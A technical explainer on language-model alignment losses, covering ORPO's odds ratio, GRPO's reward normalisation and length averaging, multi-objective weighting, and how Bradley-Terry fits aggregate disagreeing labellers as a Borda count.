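The factor $\delta$ falls towards zero as the model favours the chosen response more strongly, as the corresponding weight does in DPO. The factors $1/(1-p)$ appear because the loss uses odds rather than probabilities. Hong and colleagues write that these amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor grows with the likelihood, from 1.01 at a probability of 0.01 to 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. This looks like a slip, since they say in their next sentence that adaptation to the chosen responses accelerates as the likelihood increases, which agrees with the formula.

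The next table shows the product of the factors, which is the weight a training step puts on raising the log-probability of the chosen response and on lowering that of the rejected one. A probability ratio with a multiplier of 1 gives both responses the same weight.

| Chosen and rejected probabilities | Probability ratio, both responses | Odds ratio, chosen | Odds ratio, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
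| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.47 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.53 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

When both responses are improbable, the choice of ratio makes no difference. When both are probable and in the right order, the odds ratio pushes the chosen response up twice as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. This fits the description of a loss that favours good responses more than it penalises bad ones. But when the order is wrong, the push against the rejected response is 13 times as strong as with a probability ratio. A small $\lambda$ reduces all of these weights, and Hong and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models. The milder discrimination therefore comes from $\lambda$ and from how far the rejected response has to fall, not from a gentler push at each step.

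For a single token, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the token's underlying score is $1-p$, which shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1. The amplification factor $1/(1-p)$ also cancels this shrinkage, so an odds ratio keeps adjusting near-certain tokens that a probability ratio barely changes.

### ORPO's results

ORPO did well by the standards of early 2024. Mistral-7B, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, won 12.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4. Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same base model with a separate fine-tuning stage and then DPO, won 11.0%. Llama-2-7B reached 9.4% with ORPO, ahead of the 7.7% of Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model. In smaller experiments on Anthropic's dataset, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 42% of the time for a 125-million-parameter model and 71% for a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

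Later comparisons were less favourable to ORPO. Meng and colleagues gave it the same fine-tuned starting point as the other methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had a length-controlled win rate of 28.5%, against 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. Zhao and colleagues measured 22.9% for ORPO after one pass through their data, almost the same as the untrained starting model. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that methods with single-stage training did worse than two-stage methods. So part of ORPO's deficit may come from merging the stages rather than from its odds ratio.

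The weight $\lambda$ affects which kinds of question the model answers well. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones didn't become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. On MT-Bench, a set of questions in several categories, the model trained with $\lambda$ at 1.0 did worse than the one at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on science, humanities and role-play. Hong and colleagues infer that a larger gap makes answers to open-ended questions more appealing but harms performance on questions with definite answers. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ for the best average score is therefore also deciding how much accuracy in mathematics to give up for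 better role-play.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* directly addresses the joint fall in the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by adding a term that maintains their total length-averaged probability.

ORPO also made answers to the same prompt more alike. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured their average cosine similarity, where a higher value means less variety:

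| Model | Same prompt, DPO | Same prompt, ORPO | Different prompts, DPO | Different prompts, ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Responses to different prompts became less alike, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the model was following each instruction more specifically. They attribute the similarity within prompts to higher probabilities for the desired tokens. That is consistent with a loss that keeps adjusting near-certain tokens. But ORPO also differs from DPO in having a fine-tuning term and no reference model, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. When users want different things from the same prompt, less varied responses will satisfy fewer of them.

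### Translating losses into logic

The difference between the two ratios also has a logical interpretation. Richardson and colleagues treat "the model deems this response valid" as a statement whose probability of being true is the probability the model gives to the response. They assume that the statements about the two responses are independent. Each statement can be true or false, so there are four possible cases. A loss then compares the total probability of the cases that favour the chosen response with that of the cases that favour the rejected one.

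The next table does this for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. It compares ORPO, without its fine-tuning term, to CPO, a loss that uses a plain probability ratio and no reference model.

| Responses deemed valid | Probability | Counts in CPO for | Counts in ORPO for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.72 | Both responses | Neither response |
| Only the chosen one | 0.18 | The chosen response | The chosen response |
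| Only the rejected one | 0.08 | The rejected response | The rejected response |
| Neither | 0.02 | Neither response | Neither response |

CPO compares 0.72 + 0.18 with 0.72 + 0.08, which gives the probability ratio of 0.9 to 0.8. ORPO compares 0.18 with 0.08, which gives the odds ratio of 2.25. Both losses share the central rule that the model should not treat the rejected response as valid unless it also treats the chosen one as valid, but CPO assumes that at least one response is valid, while ORPO assumes that exactly one is.

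ORPO's assumption suits a question with one correct answer, such as whether a dose is safe. It works poorly for a choice between "400 mg" and "400 milligrams", because both are valid but a labeller who has to choose will still pick one. In the table, the case in which both are valid has a probability of 0.72, but ORPO leaves it out and bases the whole comparison on two cases with a combined probability of 0.26.

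Richardson and colleagues deliberately set length averaging aside, and their notation covers losses with or without it. But averaging matters a great deal to the contrast between odds ratios and probability ratios. When the probabilities are those of whole responses, both responses being valid has almost no probability, so including or excluding that case makes almost no difference. The assumption that exactly one response is valid affects training only when averaging makes the probabilities large. But a length-averaged probability of 0.8 means that the tokens are easy to predict, not that the response has an 80% chance of being valid. The translation is therefore best read as a description of a loss's structure, not of the probability the model assigns to a response being valid.

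The same method works for DPO, which involves four probabilities because the reference model has a view of each response too. DPO's rule is equivalent to two conditions:

- If the reference model deems the chosen response valid and the trained model deems the rejected one valid, the trained model should also deem the chosen one valid.
- If the reference model deems only the chosen response valid, the trained model should deem the rejected one invalid.

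Both conditions apply only when the reference model accepts the chosen response, so the rule does not apply when the model accepts only the rejected one, which is when correction seems most necessary. The loss still pushes in the right direction, but only because the cases it covers are restricted. Richardson and colleagues find that restriction hard to justify from first principles.

SimPO has the same logical form as DPO, but with an imaginary reference model in place of a real one. The imaginary model favours the chosen response by the same factor in every record, and the trained model has to favour it by a larger factor. The margin $\gamma$ therefore has the same problems as IPO's equal targets. It treats every preference as equally important, and it is inconsistent along a chain of preferences. Richardson and colleagues therefore exclude datasets that compare three responses in all three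 pairings.

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar interpretation from experiments. Adding a margin to ordinary DPO lowered its raw win rate from 42.3% to 39.9%, so they doubt that the margin helps SimPO by requiring a wider gap. They treat the margin as a substitute reference model and mix it with the real one. In length-averaged DPO, the mixture raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.3% to 47.5%, which suggests that the real reference model has useful information that SimPO discards.

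IPO and DPO have the same logical structure even though only IPO's loss has a finite target for the gap, so the translation into logic doesn't capture how much a preference should count. It does show how many alternatives nobody has tried. With four probabilities, Richardson and colleagues count up to 4.3 billion possible structures, though many would be useless as losses. They tested four new losses that need no reference model on a half-billion-parameter language model, using an automatic judge. The best won 52% of comparisons with CPO overall. Another won 58% on one subset of prompts and 35% on a second, so even at this small scale, the best loss depended on the prompts.

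## Rescaling rewards within groups, prompts and objectives

DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from fixed pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. The size of the scores affects how far each update moves the model, so developers usually rescale them first. This rescaling can change how much each prompt counts in training.

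### How GRPO works

The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. If $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, each answer gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. It also penalises departure from the reference model.

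Subtracting the group's mean reward compares each answer with the model's usual performance on that prompt, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. PPO gets this baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the language model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group mean instead. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

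*DeepSeekMath* gives no separate argument for dividing by the standard deviation, but there are good reasons to do it. A reward model's units are arbitrary, and after the division, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, adds that the division keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. If only one answer in 64 is correct, subtracting the mean gives it an advantage of 0.98, and dividing by the standard deviation raises that to 7.9.

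GRPO's problem is that it computes a separate divisor for every prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning practitioners typically divide by the spread of a whole batch. That also removes the arbitrary units, but it rescales every prompt by the same factor.

### What happens to preference strength

In a group of two answers, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap. The better answer therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. If a reward model scores a safe painkiller dose 5 points above a dangerous one, and a corrected spelling 0.1 points above the mistake, GRPO gives the safe dose and the corrected spelling the same advantage.

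Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two answers, the reward part of the objective depends only on how often an answer beats another from the same model. This is close to IPO's identity curve, with the comparison answers coming from the model itself.

Larger groups preserve some information about strength of preference, but only within a prompt. If three answers score 0, 1 and 10, the third gets a much larger advantage than the second. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 1 on another prompt lead to exactly the same advantages, so the comparison between prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum collected payments to measure, is lost. A developer could know that the safe dose is worth a thousand times as much as the correct spelling and use those values as rewards, but the division would remove that difference.

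### Right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and programming, a checker usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$, so training maximises the success rate. With the division, it follows

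$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, identify this function as a variance-stabilising transform. Statisticians apply it to observed proportions because the result has about the same sampling error whatever the true proportion is. This property has no obvious connection to how much a correct answer is worth.

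The formula gives an improvement a weight of 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising it by one percentage point between 50% and 60%. Under the log-odds curve in RLHF and DPO, it counts about 17 times as much.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that many training rules for right-or-wrong rewards maximise an increasing function of $p$, and that how a rule weights the answers determines the function. The table gives the weight that several rules put on a small improvement at different success rates, assuming large groups. Changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor in a rule's weights, so only comparisons within a row matter.

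| Rule | Function maximised | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Then divide by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Then divide by the mean | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Then divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Train for one success in eight attempts | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0 |

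Dividing by the variance instead of its square root would thus turn GRPO's curve into the log-odds.

Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht find that as this constant grows, the curve gets closer to the plain success rate. With a constant of 0.1 and large groups, for instance, an improvement at a 1% success rate has three times the weight of one at 50%, instead of the five times it would have without the constant.

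Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to $p$ itself. They also doubt that the choice matters much, because a sufficiently expressive model would reach the same optimum under all of them, as with the win-rate curves discussed earlier. They compare it to the choice between log loss and hinge loss, where the better option varies by task. But real models stop short of the optimum, and the curve affects which questions improve first during training.

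How people will use a model can also be a reason to choose a particular curve. A programmer who generates eight solutions and keeps whichever passes the tests benefits most from the last row of the table. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a general recipe for deriving advantages from a chosen curve. *ANCORA* (2026), which describes a self-play method for training reasoning models, targets $\log p$ by dividing by the mean, because maximising the plain success rate may not extend the range of problems a model can solve.

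Other developers shift weight towards hard prompts by multiplying GRPO's updates by the failure rate, $1-p$. The weights at success rates of 1%, 50% and 99% are then about 10, 1 and 0.1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a bonus that peaks at $p = \tfrac12$. They interpret the bonus as regularisation, which keeps some probability on wrong answers so that the model continues to explore other solutions.

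### How large the effect is with real groups

Groups in practice are often small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update when $k$ of $G$ answers are correct:

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probabilities of the correct answers, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma$. If the difference between the gradients stays the same, these are the sizes of the update in a group of eight, relative to an even split:

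| Correct answers out of 8 | With the division | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 or 6 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 or 7 | 66% | 44% |
| 0 or 8 | 0% | 0% |

An evenly split prompt gets the largest update under both rules, and the division only reduces its lead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says, however, that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". That is true of the largest single advantage, which is 2.65 in a group that splits 7–1 and 1 in a group that splits 4–4. But the average size of the advantages is 0.66 in the first group and 1 in the second.

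Small groups also weaken the effect on very hard prompts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time, and the prompt then contributes no update. Averaged over groups of eight, an improvement at 1% has only 1.4 times the weight of one at 50%, not five times. Groups of two have no difficulty bias for right-or-wrong rewards, because every group with one success and one failure has the same standard deviation, but they also erase the size of the difference between graded rewards.

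Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. With very large groups, the division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. At that group size, 44% of the problems would produce a unanimous group and no update.

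In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. This benefit may not carry over to a language model, which shares its weights across problems. Each simulated problem had a separate parameter, so progress on one took nothing away from another. The division also at least doubles the size of every update, so unless the learning rate was lowered to compensate, part of the gap may come from faster training.

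### How GRPO combines the reward with the reference model

In RLHF, the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Vojnovic and Yun work out the corresponding formula for GRPO by finding where training stops changing the model. Let $a(y)$ be the expected advantage of answer $y$ minus the average expected advantage of the model's own answers. Then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

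The penalty is one reason for the difference. For each sampled answer, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence by $\pi_0/\pi - \log(\pi_0/\pi) - 1$, which is convenient because it is never negative. The estimate is correct on average when the samples come from the current model. But training follows the slope of the penalty, which matches that of the reverse KL divergence, an average over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended this. With this penalty, GRPO reduces the probability of bad answers less than an exponential would. When $a/\beta$ is −3, an answer keeps a quarter of its reference probability, whereas an exponential would multiply that probability by 0.05 before rescaling.

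The division is the other reason. Dividing the rewards by their spread has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that spread, so the penalty weakens as the model settles on one answer. Take a prompt with two possible answers, fixed rewards and large groups. The size of the reward gap cancels, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer ends up with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

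With $\beta$ at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, this is 99.8%. Suppose a reward model scores "400 mg" 0.01 points above "400 milligrams", and the reference model writes each half the time. GRPO would push the model to write "400 mg" almost always. With the same $\beta$, RLHF would have it write "400 mg" 56% of the time. To recover RLHF's formula, a developer would have to remove the division and use the ordinary KL penalty.

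This matters mainly for training on learned rewards. When training models on mathematics, developers often leave out the penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, because a checker doesn't become less accurate when the model moves away from the reference model.

### Dividing by length

The original GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, as SimPO does with log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe how this biases training towards shorter answers when the model is right and longer answers when it is wrong. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. When answers are correct, each token in a shorter one is reinforced more strongly.

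DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was developing reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may have come from the division.

They also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by response length, although the standard PPO objective does not. (*DeepSeekMath* also includes the division in its statement of PPO.) They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into sequences of fixed length, so dividing by the length improves numerical stability and affects every sequence equally. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so dividing by length changes what the model learns.

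Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without a loss in reasoning performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, after 27 hours on eight graphics processors. The comparison with GRPO changed both divisions at once, so it can't show what each change contributed, though wrong answers should get shorter if Liu and colleagues are right about length.

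*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so every token in the group counts equally and longer answers get more total weight. The DAPO team wanted the model to learn more from good long answers and to be penalized more for long stretches of gibberish. As printed, the formula still divides by each group's own token count, so a token counts for less on prompts that tend to get long answers. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

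Developers have largely moved away from the original averaging. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes the token-level loss as widely adopted in reinforcement learning libraries, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that omit length normalisation.

### Whether dropping the standard deviation helps

Researchers agree less about the standard deviation. The DAPO team kept it, but discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong and sampled more prompts to replace them. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50% overall. The token-level loss raised it from 41% to 42%, and replacing the discarded groups raised it from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. Ensuring that each prompt produced some update therefore seems to have mattered a lot in this system, although the gains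 might have differed if the team had added the changes in another order.

A more direct test comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to express their uncertainty accurately. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the standard deviation raised scores by 0.06 on average across tasks. The gain is worthwhile given that competing methods score about 0.67, but it comes from one model and the unusual task of expressing uncertainty.

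Removing the division also has a drawback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes: questions that the model mostly gets wrong but occasionally gets right lose weight, and those rare successes may be especially useful to learn from. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer without becoming more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. Bay and Yearick advise developers to choose based on whether they care more about the average success rate or about progress on the hardest problems. This seems the better advice, because the two rules have different objectives, and a benchmark that reports average accuracy already favours one of them.

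### Several objectives at once

Developers often score answers on more than one quality, such as helpfulness and safety, and choose a weight for each. They can then add up the weighted scores and normalise the total, or normalise each score separately and add up the results.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that normalising the total preserves the ratios between the chosen weights. Normalising each score separately does not. If $w_i$ is the chosen weight on objective $i$ and $s_i$ is the spread of its scores within the group, the weight that training applies is

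$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

Suppose a developer gives helpfulness and safety equal weight. In one group, the helpfulness scores have a spread of 2 and the safety scores a spread of 1, so the effective weight on safety is 67%. Later in training, nearly every answer is safe and the spread of the safety scores falls to 0.1. The effective weight on safety then rises to 95%, even though the remaining differences in safety may be mostly noise in the scoring.

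Rownak and colleagues also show that no weight can change by a factor larger than the ratio of the largest spread to the smallest, which is 20 in the second case. But if all the spreads differ, developers get exactly the weights they chose only if they care about a single objective. The spreads change as the model changes, so the distortion can change after the developer chooses the weights.

There is also a good argument for normalising each objective separately. If helpfulness scores have a spread of 2 and safety scores a spread of 0.1, and the developer normalises only the total, helpfulness almost entirely determines which answers get a positive advantage. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, normalise each dimension separately so that none can dominate through its scale alone. They worry that a model trained on a single score tends to exploit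 whichever quality affects the score most, such as length.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Its answers were also about 15% shorter. But the method also uses a reward model with several dimensions and a monitor that reweights them during training, so the result supports the whole system but doesn't isolate the effect of separate normalisation.

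Which method is better depends on whether the scores have meaningful units. In their work on a hybrid truck engine, Rownak and colleagues divide each objective, such as fuel use, battery wear or exhaust emissions, by a fixed reference value before applying the weights, so equal weights have a definite meaning. Two reward models fitted to different labellers have no common unit, so equal weights on their scores may not correspond to anything the developer intended.

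A developer of language models could borrow the fixed reference value, for example by measuring the spread of each score once, on the reference model's answers, and dividing by that number throughout training. This would remove the arbitrary units without letting the trade-off drift as the model changes. The developer would still be assuming that a typical difference in safety matters as much as a typical difference in helpfulness, unless they chose different weights for the two.

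## Averaging over people who disagree

Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people without recording who gave which. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels then has to give each answer one reward, even if people wanted different things. When the loss uses a sigmoid, the fitted reward gap between two answers isn't the average of people's own gaps, and it can even favour the answer with the lower average reward.

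### Pooling before inverting the link

Suppose that two thirds of labellers prefer A to B by a utility gap of 1.5, and the other third prefer B to A by a gap of 4. If everyone's choices follow the sigmoid, people in the first group pick A 82% of the time and people in the second group pick it 2% of the time. The pooled share for A is

$$\tfrac23\,\sigma(1.5) + \tfrac13\,\sigma(-4) = 0.551$$

The log-odds of 0.551 are 0.20, so a Bradley-Terry fit scores A 0.20 higher than B. But the average utility gap is $\tfrac23(1.5) - \tfrac13(4) = -0.33$, so B has the higher average utility.

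The results differ because the sigmoid flattens out. Someone with a gap of 4 already votes for B nearly every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their votes. If the smaller group cared ten times as much, A's share would fall only to 54.5%, and the fit would still score A higher. Averaging votes and then inverting the link gives the same answer as averaging utilities only if the link is linear over the whole range of gaps.

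Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much weight each person gets. They assume that a person's utility for an answer is a linear combination of the answer's features, with coefficients that differ between people, and that feature differences between answers are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's coefficients. Each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

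A person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because the weight on those preferences shrinks only in proportion to their strength. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the people who care most are ignored in the limit. By their formula, someone whose gaps are typically around 10 has 1.9 times the influence of someone with the same tastes and gaps around 1. Average utility would give the first person ten times the influence, so the fit is closer to one person, one vote.

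### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

With more than two answers, we can say exactly which voting rule the fit follows. Take one prompt, and let $p(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person picks $y$ over $z$. Suppose both answers in each comparison are independent draws from the same source $\mu$, the data are unlimited, and every answer can have any reward. The average log loss is

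$$L(r) = -\sum_{y}\sum_{z} \mu(y)\,\mu(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Each answer appears in this sum both as a winner and as a loser. Collecting both kinds of term, the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is

$$\mu(y)\sum_z \mu(z)\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - p(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero, so

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,p(y \succ z) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

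The left side is the Borda score, the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. IPO maximises the Borda score directly, so without a penalty, RLHF, DPO and IPO all rank the same answer highest.

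Real reward models can't set each answer's reward independently, because the same weights score every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, for linear reward models and a wide class of losses, this constraint can make the fitted model rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone in the population prefers the same one. The proof doesn't establish how often that happens.

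### Broad acceptability and its critics

Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that fewer people love, and critics complain that this leads to bland choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this effect, along with any deliberate safety training, may help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but the theorem alone doesn't show how much of the blandness comes from the loss.

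An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrates the complaint. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. However, it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the fitted rewards are nearly equal, with a gap of about 0.01. It would be an exaggeration to say that the fit strongly promotes mediocrity in this case.

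Borda can also fail to rank the Condorcet winner first, meaning the answer that beats every other answer head to head. Suppose 60 people rank a brief answer first, a thorough one second and a rambling one third, while 40 rank them thorough, rambling, brief. The brief answer beats each rival 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons on average. The thorough answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the rambling one, for an average of 70%, so Borda ranks it first. There is a case for this result, since nobody ranks the thorough answer last and 40 people rank the brief one last.

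The same example shows how people can manipulate the rule. If the 60 pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the thorough one, the thorough answer's average falls to 40% and their favourite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. A single annotator among thousands would gain very little, but an organised group of users might gain more.

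### Near-duplicates and sampling

A Borda score depends on the alternatives as well as on the people. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer about painkillers to a thorough one, 55% prefer the brief answer to a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and 70% prefer the thorough answer to that suggestion. The next table gives the Borda scores with one version of the pharmacist answer in the dataset and with two paraphrases of it. It assumes that people are indifferent between the paraphrases, that the comparisons draw every answer equally often, and that an answer compared with itself gets half a win.

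| Answer | One pharmacist answer | Two paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Thorough | 0.533 | 0.575 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.417 | 0.438 each |

The paraphrase gives the thorough answer another easy win and moves it into first place, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues argue that language models make this problem especially likely, because their samples tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer. The number of paraphrases in a dataset depends on how developers sampled and filtered the text.

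They describe a remedy that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers closest to it. Two paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. As with margins based on semantic distance, the developer still has to decide which answers count as close.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a utility for each answer option in each political group, then varied how often each option appeared as an alternative. Changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 percentage points in the sampling distribution was enough. The sensitivity therefore occurs with real survey data as well as in invented examples. But the survey answers record people's own views and plans, such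 as how likely they are to consider an electric car, so the rate could be quite different for chatbot answers.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every $p(y \succ z)$ in the proof then becomes 1, 0 or, for a tie, ½, and an answer's Borda score becomes the share of alternatives that it beats by majority. Ranking by the number of majority contests won is the Copeland rule. (If the majority labels never conflict, the rewards grow without limit, so the fit also needs a small penalty on their size.)

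Copeland picks the brief answer in both examples above because that answer wins every majority contest. Like the hinge loss, Copeland ignores the size of the majority. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that several answers often tie for first place, and that noise in the data then determines which one wins. The paper likens ordinary RLHF to Copeland, but by the theorem above, this is true only if developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. With one label per pair, the model is fit to individual votes and follows Borda.

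Most votes still go to the answer with the higher average utility if the gap varies symmetrically around its average from person to person, so that for everyone who favours A by some amount more than average, someone else favours it by the same amount less. Aouad and colleagues use this in their sign estimator, which replaces the log loss with a count of the records that the model ranks wrongly. The method wouldn't help in the opening example, because the disagreement there isn't symmetric and most votes go to A.

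The sign estimator lacks much of the convenience of the log loss. A count of errors is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful slope, and minimizing it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues approximate it with a sigmoid that gets steeper during training. They warn that replacing it with a convex loss, such as the logistic or hinge, would essentially restore the original bias.

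To test the sign estimator, they had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,834 pairs of answers in the role of 200 personas, each based on a real person's responses to about 500 survey questions. With an ordinary fit, the model ranked about 12% of pairs differently from average utility, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator did better even though the personas didn't satisfy its symmetry assumption, so it seems fairly robust, but simulating 200 people with a language model may understate how much they differ.

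### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the labeller is, what instructions they had, and what mistakes they made. The Borda theorem applies to all of these, not only to differences between labellers, because its proof doesn't depend on why the labels differ.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units, but if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, 80% vote against including the information and training removes it.

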